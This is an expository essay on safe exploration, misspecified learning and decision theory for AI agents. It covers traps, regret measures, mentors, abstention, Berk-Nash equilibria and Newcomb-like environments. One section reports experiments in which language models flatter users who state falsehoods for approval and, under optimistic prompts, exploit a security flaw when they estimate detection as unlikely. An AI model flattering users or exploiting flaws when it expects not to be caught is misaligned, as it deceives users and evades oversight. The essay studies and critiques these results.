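AIXI can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a reward of 1/2 at each step or try an action that pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. It initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to the action paying from the start and 1/2 to it never paying. One early attempt raises the agent's expected discounted average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step. But if an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1/103, and trying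 again is no longer worth the lost reward. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point, given what happens to agents that never stop.

### Standards that forgive ruin

Asymptotic optimality is also a flawed measure of success, because it compares the agent only with the best it can still do. In Hell, the agent and the best policy both earn 0, so there is no gap between them. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can become weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap. Plaut and colleagues note that some definitions of regret have the same flaw, because the comparison policy is evaluated in the states the agent has reached.

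Deviation regret, the standard that Elelimy and colleagues propose in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* for agents that never stop learning, is a more careful version of the same idea. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy. At each step, they compare the expected reward with and without the change, starting from the agent's actual history:

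$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big( E[\,G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}] - E[\,G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's way of choosing policies, $h_{t-1}$ is its history so far, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from step $t$. In the long run, this average should fall to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to Hell. Taking the other action at the first step would have gained it about 10, but no later deviation gains anything. After 1,000 steps, its deviation regret is 0.01 and still falling, while its ordinary regret is 1,000.

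Elelimy and colleagues defend this verdict with an example. An agent receives a reward of 2 per step in one state and 1 per step in another, and each move between them gives a reward of $-10$. Its discount factor is 1/2. Once the agent is in the worse state, it should stay, because staying is worth 2 and moving back is worth $-10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 4 = -8$. They see no point in comparing its future with what it could have had if it had never moved. This is right as advice about what to do next, but it is less useful to someone deciding which agent to build, who wants to know whether the agent will make the bad move in the first place.

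In another of their examples, going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that goes left by default will collect more reward than a far better learner that happens to go right. Elelimy and colleagues argue that one uninformed choice should not determine which agent is better. This is convincing when the choice is uninformed, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. But real dangers often come with warnings, and deviation regret penalizes a car just as little for driving past a sign saying that the bridge is out, because the loss occurs once and its share of the average shrinks as $T$ grows.

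Deviation regret is better at detecting failures from which the agent could recover. Elelimy and colleagues used the algorithm PPO to train ten agents on a simulated swimmer, each for 50 million steps without restarts. All ten learned for a while but had stopped performing well by about 20 million steps. To test whether the agents could have done better, the researchers used saved copies of each agent's earlier neural networks as deviations. After an agent had failed, its best saved copy would almost always have earned more from the same point. The agents had therefore lost a skill rather than fallen into a trap, which a drop in average reward alone would not show.

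An agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience, but the proof of this assumes that it takes every action with at least some fixed probability at every step. This is reckless if one action is fatal. Even with a probability of 0.001 per step, the agent has a 99.3 per cent chance of taking that action within 5,000 steps.

### Asking for help

Counting regret from the start penalizes mistakes that cannot be undone, but low regret is then impossible without further assumptions. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The paper instead lets the agent hand decisions to an adviser and proves a regret bound when the true environment is one of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues describe the result as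 requiring only that the adviser avoid unsafe actions and sometimes take the best one.

Cohen and colleagues use a mentor for much more general environments. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise maximizes expected reward. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps. However, only its exploration is safe. It can still enter a trap while maximizing reward if it generalizes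 badly from what it has seen, and the guarantee would then compare it only with a mentor in the same trap.

Plaut and colleagues close this gap by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. Their agent may also face infinitely many states, so it can't ask about each one. It has to transfer advice between similar states, which requires an assumption they call local generalization:

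$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, $m(s)$ is the mentor's action in $s$, and $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between states $s$ and $s'$. The constant $L$ limits how much worse it can be to use advice from a nearby state. The agent first works out what action it would take by itself. If the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

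An agent that leaves the mentor's path once can lose up to $T$ steps of reward, so reducing its risk per step isn't enough. If the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor adds up to $R$ over its life, the proof limits its regret to $(T+1)R$. $R$ must therefore shrink as $T$ grows, so an agent with a longer life needs a stricter test of similarity.

Both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and about 530,000 for ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably about as dangerous as a 3.1-millimetre one, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the two must count as very different. An agent that follows its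 mentor into Hell also has zero regret, because regret is measured relative to the mentor.

### Declining to act

A mentor may not be available for every machine. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round, the agent sees an input $x$ in $n$-dimensional space. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well at the origin, which represents familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

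Their algorithm abstains whenever the input is further than $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region inside this limit into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. With a million rounds and $L = 1$, the limit is about 14, so a mistake inside it costs about 14 at most. The agent can afford a few of those. Apart from a constant factor, its expected regret is at most

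$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot P(\|x\| \ge \ln T)$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the cost of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round goes to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. If the expected distance of an input from the origin is infinite, some reward function gives an agent that always acts in the first round infinite expected regret. But caution can't help when every input is very unfamiliar. If all inputs lie at distance $T$, acting might always earn 1 or always lose $LT - 1$. A single attempt could lose an amount proportional to $T$, and never acting could forgo a total reward of $T$.

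The guarantee depends on abstaining being safe, as it is for a program that can decline to suggest a diagnosis but not for a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation. The algorithm must also know $L$ and the amount of noise in advance. Its mistakes are severe only relative to a given number of rounds, so it does not deal with traps that last forever.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

Regret measures the distance from the best possible result, so a large regret can mean either ruin or a modest success where a great one was possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer would get without deploying an agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible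 description. An agent with expected value $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In their grid example, people have already moved the world close to a desirable state and continue to improve it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a value of 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so it is 0.5-catastrophic. In the computer game Minecraft, the orthogonal value might correspond to replacing a carefully built city with random blocks. This is far worse than having no agent but better than what a malicious agent would do, such as building a city of giant spiders for a designer who is terrified of them.

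Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty rather than the agent's beliefs, because an agent with a dogmatic prior would rate its own policy as optimal. They also count everything that happens after deployment, so an agent that ruins its prospects does not score well merely by doing its best afterwards. But because the definition uses an average, an agent can score well despite a small chance of ruin. In the grid example, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of a value of 9 and a 1 per cent chance of 0 has an expected value of 8.91, well above the baseline.

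### What a cautious agent has to know

In the original Heaven or Hell problem, caution doesn't help the agent choose. Maximin can't decide between the two actions because both have the same worst case. Adding an option to do nothing helps only if the agent knows that doing nothing is safe. AIXI's hypotheses include environments in which any given action leads to Hell, and others in which doing nothing does. A dogmatic prior can therefore make an agent avoid doing nothing just as easily as it can make it avoid acting.

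All the methods that work start with some knowledge of danger. A mentor already has this knowledge, while an agent that abstains needs to know which inputs are familiar and how quickly rewards can worsen as inputs become less familiar. The agent's model also has to preserve this knowledge. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments where the average result of each action is predicted to be the same, but crossing some terrain risks an irreversible failure in only one. A planner that predicts only these averages makes the same choice in both, so it either takes an unnecessary detour in one or runs too great a risk in the other. A planner that keeps the possible outcomes separate can choose correctly in both.

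An agent could learn some of what it needs from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues suggest that someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may become more careful about food in general. But the person has to judge which other foods are similarly dangerous, and they can't test that judgement on a lethal food.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Parents can do this because they know roughly which falls are survivable, largely from other people's falls. Nobody has experience of a new kind of danger, so an agent facing one has to rely on cases it assumes are similar.

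## Learners whose hypotheses are all false

An agent that judges a new danger by familiar ones may be wrong about which of them are similar. Evidence can correct this mistake only if a better hypothesis is available to the agent. We should generally expect the true one to be unavailable because, according to what reinforcement learning researchers call the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than any agent that has to act in it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) derives this from the agent being part of its environment, which always has more capacity than anything it contains, so giving the agent more memory doesn't remove the problem.

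Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, conclude that a small agent has to choose which information to take in, keep and discard. Suppose a coin's chance of heads switches between 0.2 and 0.8 every thousand tosses, and the agent can only represent a coin with a fixed chance. If it counts every toss equally, its estimate settles near 0.5, which is always off by about 0.3. If it counts only the last 50 tosses, its estimate is usually within about 0.1 of the truth, except just after a switch. An agent that forgets old tosses in this way never finishes learning and can repeat old mistakes.

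### Belief gathers on the closest hypothesis

An agent can apply Bayes' rule even if all its hypotheses are false. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that its belief then gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If an observation $y$ has true probability $Q(y)$ and hypothesis $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y)$, the divergence is

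$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}$$

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which it underestimates the probability of what happens. The divergence is 0 only if every probability the hypothesis assigns is correct. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, so over many observations the odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

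*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only four chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences of these hypotheses from the truth are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3 by about 790 to 1, and in the long run the agent becomes certain of 0.6.

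If the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, both are equally far from the fair coin's true value of 0.5, and its belief never settles. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about 10, and a lead of 10 gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for the hypothesis it favours. The lead changes infinitely often as the tosses continue, so the agent keeps moving from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

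### Actions that produce their own evidence

Most agents influence what they observe, whereas an agent's actions don't affect how a coin lands. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who overestimates their own talent. Suppose average output is (talent + effort) × return, where the true talent and the true return are both 1, and the worker's payoff is output minus $a^2/2$, where $a$ is their effort. The best effort is 1, which gives an average payoff of $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The worker is sure that their talent is 2, so they estimate only the return and set their effort equal to that estimate.

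At an effort of 1, the worker expects an output of 3 but gets 2 on average. They conclude that the return is only 2/3 and reduce their effort to 2/3. Output falls to 1.67, from which they infer a return of 0.625, so they reduce their effort again. Effort eventually settles at 0.618. Average output is then 1.618, exactly what a talent of 2 and a return of 0.618 would produce, so nothing the worker observes contradicts their beliefs. Their payoff is about 1.43 instead of 1.5.

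This resting point is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for games and for single agents. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the long-run share of action $a$. The best-fitting hypotheses are those that minimize the divergence averaged over the agent's own actions:

$$\Theta(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

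The shares $\sigma$ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief gives probability only to hypotheses in $\Theta(\sigma)$ and every action with a positive share has the highest expected utility under that belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends the concept to MDPs that never end.

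*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that an agent can get stuck in a similar way even if the truth is among its hypotheses. In one example, action $x$ has an average result of $10 + 10x$. The agent has to learn the intercept and the slope, and its best action equals the slope it believes is correct. If it believes the average result is $35 + 5x$, it chooses $x = 5$, expects an average of 60 and gets it. Trying a second action would expose the error, as it would for AIXI's untested pessimistic beliefs.

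Even if the worker experimented by alternating between efforts of 0 and 2, the best-fitting return would be 0.7, still well below the true value of 1. No return fits both results if talent is assumed to be 2.

Behaviour may also never converge. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the low price brings in far more money. The monopolist assumes that sales follow a straight line, $\alpha - \beta \times \text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The true line has $\alpha = 42$ and $\beta = 4$. After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line is $40 - 3 \times \text{price}$, which predicts 10 sales at the high price and revenue of 100, compared with 68 at the low price. The monopolist raises the price, sells only 2 units on average, and eventually returns to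 the low price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the high price 1/36 of the time.

For such cases, *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) defines a larger set of actions. A set is self-justifying if each action in it is best under some belief that fits data generated by actions in the set. The rationalizable actions are the largest such set, which contains every action that an agent takes infinitely often. This limits long-run behaviour even without a proof that the behaviour converges.

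### Flattery and approval

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models that agree with users who are wrong. In their model, a system can flatter the user or correct them, and it receives either approval or disapproval. The true chances of approval are $p_S$ for flattery and $p_H$ for honesty, but the system has to describe both with one number, $\theta$. It assumes that flattery wins approval with probability $\theta$ and honesty with probability $1-\theta$, as if users rewarded either agreement or accuracy but never both.

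If the system flatters a share $\pi$ of the time, its best-fitting belief is

$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and it flatters whenever $\theta^*$ exceeds 1/2. Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of flattering answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. A system that always flatters learns that $\theta = 0.6$ and infers that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time. A system that is always honest learns that $\theta = 0.2$ and stays honest. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria, and the past decides between them: the system flatters if it has flattered more than 75 per cent of the time so far.

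If users rarely approve of anything, neither habit lasts. If they approve of flattery 20 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent, then after a long period of flattery the learner expects honesty to win approval 80 per cent of the time. After a long period of honesty, it expects flattery to win approval 60 per cent of the time.

| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | System that confuses the two | System that knows both rates |
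|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | flatters | flatters |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | honest | honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | either, depending on its past | honest |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | switches back and forth | honest |

In this model, honesty is the only rationalizable behaviour if and only if $p_H$ is above 1/2 and $p_S$ is below it, so rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough. The switching depends on how much the system remembers. If it remembers everything, it tends towards flattering a steady 25 per cent of the time in the last case, rather than alternating between long periods of honesty and flattery. Xu and colleagues use the same equations for confident falsehoods, with fluency in place of agreement.

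### The experiments on language models

Xu and colleagues tested six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model answered "AGREE" or "CORRECT". The researchers prompted the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the record of past answers for what earned a reward. The model saw only its last ten interactions. The researchers combined ten approval rates for flattery with ten for honesty, ran ten trials of 50 steps for each combination, and measured behaviour over the last fifth of each trial.

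The results followed the predicted pattern. When only honesty usually won approval, the median rate of flattery was near zero for all six models, and when only flattery did, they flattered almost all the time. When both usually won approval, the results varied widely between trials. The models switched answers most often when both usually failed.

These results fit the false belief in the theory, but a learner with no false assumption could also produce them. Suppose it estimates the two approval rates separately, considers every rate equally likely at first, and always chooses the answer with the higher estimate. If it has flattered ten times and won approval six times, it estimates the rate for flattery at $7/12 \approx 0.58$ and the rate for honesty, which it hasn't tried, at 0.5, so it continues to flatter. If it has won approval only twice, its estimate for flattery is 0.25 and it switches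 to honesty. Honest answers then push the failed flattery out of the ten-step record, and if honesty also fails, the learner switches back. This learner has the truth among its hypotheses but explores too little and forgets too fast. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with a system that already knows both rates, so their results do not rule this learner out.

A different record could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a model's record contains eight flattering answers, six of them approved, and two honest answers, both approved. The system in the theory counts six results in favour of flattery and four against, so it flatters. The learner with separate estimates puts the approval rate at 0.70 for flattery and 0.75 for honesty, so it corrects the user. Asking the models to predict the approval rate of an answer they hadn't tried would test the explanations even more directly.

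The experiment also left the models' parameters unchanged, and the models adapted only to the record in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about what a model learns in training. Answering "AGREE" to raise a score, as instructed, differs from misleading a real user.

The second experiment concerned deception. At each of 50 steps, a model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if detected. Exploiting has the higher expected score when the risk of detection is below 0.45. The researchers tested eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1 and gave the models three different prompts. One described an optimistic hacker who estimates the risk at below 10 per cent and rarely changes this estimate, even after failures. Another described a cautious researcher who estimates it at above 90 per cent and puts safety first.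 The third told the model to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent.

The optimists exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain and each attempt lost about 100 points. The pessimists almost never did, even when there was no risk and they gave up 90 points a step. With the third prompt, models exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when it exceeded 0.45. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that an agent's prior beliefs, rather than the real risk, determine whether it is safe. But they told the models what to believe and not to revise those beliefs, and two of the prompts also assigned a character. The experiment shows that the models followed these instructions, which is not evidence that they had a false model of the world beforehand.

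Newer generations have replaced GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the tested models already included a successor to Qwen2.5. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current systems flatter or deceive.

Xu and colleagues recommend building systems that cannot believe a dangerous action is safe, for example by preventing a risk-assessing component from reporting a low risk. This protection depends on the stakes. A system that always puts the risk of detection at 90 per cent or more will still exploit the flaw if success is worth more than 1,000 points. When it does refrain, it does so only because it expects to be caught.

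### Doubting every model at once

The worker and the monopolist never suspect that all their hypotheses might be false. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies agents that do, and distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is right, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that no distribution in the set is right. Maximin over a credal set deals with ambiguity. Infra-Bayesian agents go further by using sets of distributions as hypotheses, so the true distribution only has to lie in one of the sets.

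Formenti's agents follow a rule from decision theory. For each model $q$ that the agent takes seriously, it values an action at

$$V_q(a) = \min_p \left\{ E_p[u(a)] + \lambda\, D(p\,\|\,q) \right\}$$

and then combines these values, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. The minimum covers every distribution $p$, including ones that the agent has no particular reason to believe. The second term is a penalty that grows with the distance from $q$, so wild alternatives count for little. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls these alternatives a "protective belt" around the agent's models. A small $\lambda$ means that the agent trusts its models less.

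For example, suppose the optimist in the deception experiment has only one model, which puts the risk of detection at 10 per cent. Exploiting the flaw then has an expected score of 80. With $\lambda = 100$ the value falls to about 51, which is still more than the 10 points for reporting the flaw. With $\lambda = 50$ it falls to about 7.5, so the agent reports the flaw, even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed. However, the agent's evidence does not determine $\lambda$, and a low value makes the agent avoid every gamble, including good ones.

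Doubt of this kind would not stop the flatterer from flattering. It expects approval 60 per cent of the time for flattery and 40 per cent for honesty. The same $\lambda$ lowers both values, so flattery always keeps the higher one. The agent needs to doubt the particular assumption that links the two rates, and it cannot tell from a general distrust which assumption that is.

In Formenti's equilibrium, each player chooses a best action by this rule, and what the player observes must not rule out any of the models they use. This is stricter than a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which requires only the best available fit. At the monopolist's equilibrium, the best-fitting line predicts 6.7 sales at the high price, while actual sales average 2. A long enough sales record would refute that line, but no other line the monopolist considers fits better. The flatterer's belief passes the stricter test because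 it predicts the approval of flattery exactly. Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer equilibria, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not always leave more.

### What does a probability mean if every hypothesis is false?

Someone who is sure a hypothesis is false should normally give it a probability of 0. Yet the agent that considered four possible values for the chance of heads would become almost certain of 0.6, even if it knew from the start that none of the four was exactly right. If its probabilities make sense, they must measure something other than how strongly it believes each hypothesis is true.

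Formenti reads an agent's probabilities for its models as beliefs about which model fits best. An agent can reasonably have such beliefs, because one of the models must be at least as close to the truth as the others. But Bayes' rule does not give the right probabilities for them. Suppose an agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, starts with them equally likely, and sees 55 heads in 100 tosses. Bayes' rule then gives 0.75 a probability of 99.998 per cent. But 0.75 is the closer of the two only if the true chance is above 1/2, and someone who initially considers every chance equally likely should be only about 84 per cent sure of that. Bayes' rule gives a far higher figure because it assumes that the true chance is either 0.25 or 0.75.

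How close a false belief is to the truth also depends on what it is used for. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, people choose how hard to work under a tax whose rate rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of $z$ is $0.1z^2$, and an effort of $x$ earns $x$ on average and costs $x^2/2$. The best effort is 0.83. Someone who believes that the tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate and chooses 0.91, which is too high. Someone who believes that the tax is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of income learns the right rate for an extra unit of income and chooses 0.83. Both beliefs are false, but the second does no harm in this decision. It could mislead someone considering a job with a much higher income.

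A more modest answer is to treat the probabilities as weights for combining predictions, as when AIXI's mixture is read as a pool of predictors. This justifies Bayes' rule without assuming that any hypothesis is true. If four hypotheses start with equal weights, their mixture always gives the observed data at least a quarter of the probability that the best of them gives. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, however long it continues. This is the best-supported of the answers, but the guarantee covers only what the agent observes. The flatterer and the overconfident worker both predict the results of their own actions perfectly and are mistaken only about actions they don't take.

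The agent could also reserve some probability for "none of these". This describes its state of mind most accurately, but "none of these" makes no predictions, so the agent can't use Bayes' rule to decide when to raise that probability. If the agent attaches a definite prediction to it, such as even odds on every toss, it becomes one more hypothesis that may be false. The agent can instead check whether its observations are close to what the leading hypothesis predicts. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and 500 would be more than six standard deviations too few. An agent that saw only 500 would have good reason to look for new hypotheses.

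The overconfident worker would pass any such check at an effort of 0.618. To discover the mistake, they would have to try a different effort. At an effort of 1, they expect an output of 1.85 and would get 2 on average. If the random variation in output has a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 190 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. The worker would expect to lose 0.07 on each attempt compared with their usual effort, but would actually gain 0.07 on average.

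## Newcomb's problem and a worst-case learner

The overconfident worker's output depended on how hard they actually worked. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the result also depends on how the agent is disposed to choose. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

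Suppose the forecast is right with probability $\alpha$, whatever the agent does. The expected prizes, given each choice, are

$$V_{\text{one}} = 1{,}000{,}000\,\alpha, \qquad V_{\text{both}} = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-\alpha)$$

Taking one box has the higher value when the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box is worth 900,000 dollars and taking both is worth 101,000.

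### The causal and the evidential answer

Evidential decision theory ranks options by these conditional values and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the choice can't change the probability $q$ that it is full. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$, so causal decision theory recommends taking both for every $q$. A friend who could see into the opaque box would also advise taking both, whether it was full or empty.

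The philosopher David Lewis objected that following the evidential theory amounts to managing the news. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, and coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee would be good news about one's genes, but it would not protect the heart. Evidential theorists reply that someone who notices their craving already has evidence of the gene, so drinking the coffee adds none. They also point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a disposition to take one box, and that by the time of the choice it is too late to acquire it.

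Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that the evidential theory is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem reveals the flaw, because several rival theories also recommend taking one box. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory and other cases support the evidential one. Kment therefore proposes a third theory, in which we judge a decision by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds that match ours in everything the decision does not causally affect.

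The dispute matters less to a designer who writes the agent's program before the predictor inspects it. The program then causes the prediction, so even a causal decision theorist should write a program that takes only one box.

### Environments that react to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies such cases by letting the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In its practical example, the makers of self-driving cars choose a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. In this trial, careful driving may prevent many accidents for a small loss of time. But once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, people start to cut them off, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

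In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may contain 10 and the other contains 5. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One box is then worth $10p$ and both are worth $10p + 5$. The value of the whole policy is

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields a reward of 10. But a learner that estimates the value of each action finds at every $p$ that taking both boxes yields 5 more. It therefore takes both boxes increasingly often, and its reward falls towards 5.

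Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value for an agent that follows that policy. Suppose a learner increasingly chooses the actions it rates highest, and its ratings become accurate if its policy settles. Then it can settle only on a policy that is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring may still settle on taking one box, because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

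Their most damaging example has two actions with values

$$R_1 = 1 - 100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad R_2 = -100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first action. We can picture a night guard with two routes and burglars who exploit any regular habit. The first route is always better by 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every night, which is worth −24. The best policy takes it with probability 0.505 and is worth about 0.5. It is not ratifiable, so a learner that rates each route separately can't settle on it.

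A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, but a learner may fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where it expects to find the traveller. Avoiding Death is worth 10. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability $p$, the policy is worth $20p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, the only ratifiable policy. A learner that takes its top-rated action almost every time never mixes the two equally, so its policy never settles. In a variant where the ideal is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, a learner that moved gradually from random choice to its top-rated action reliably found the right mixture if it made the change slowly enough.

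### Plans that survive an observation

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their environment fully. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it may treat every second digit of a sequence as a fair coin toss and leave the others unspecified. Each hypothesis is therefore a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

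The difficulty is how to learn. Updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a lamp either stays dark, which ends the interaction, or lights up, after which the agent chooses a bold or a safe action. There are two possible worlds, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

| | World P | World Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lamp lights | 0.8 | 0.2 |
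| Reward if it stays dark | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the bold action | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before seeing the lamp, the agent values a plan to be bold at $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ in both P and Q, although in Q the reward comes when the lamp is dark. A plan to be safe is worth 0.4 in P and 0.9 in Q. The worst case is 0.8 for the bold plan and 0.4 for the safe one, so the agent plans to be bold. If the lamp lights, an agent that updates each world separately switches to the safe action, because the worst case is now 0 for the bold action and 0.5 for the safe one.

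Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing two extra numbers with each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version for finite problems. Each member of the set consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a return $f$, the total reward of a history, at

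$$\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b$$

The scale records how well the distribution predicted what has happened. The offset records the expected reward from branches that did not happen. After an observation, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\, E_\mu[(1-L)f]\,\big)$$

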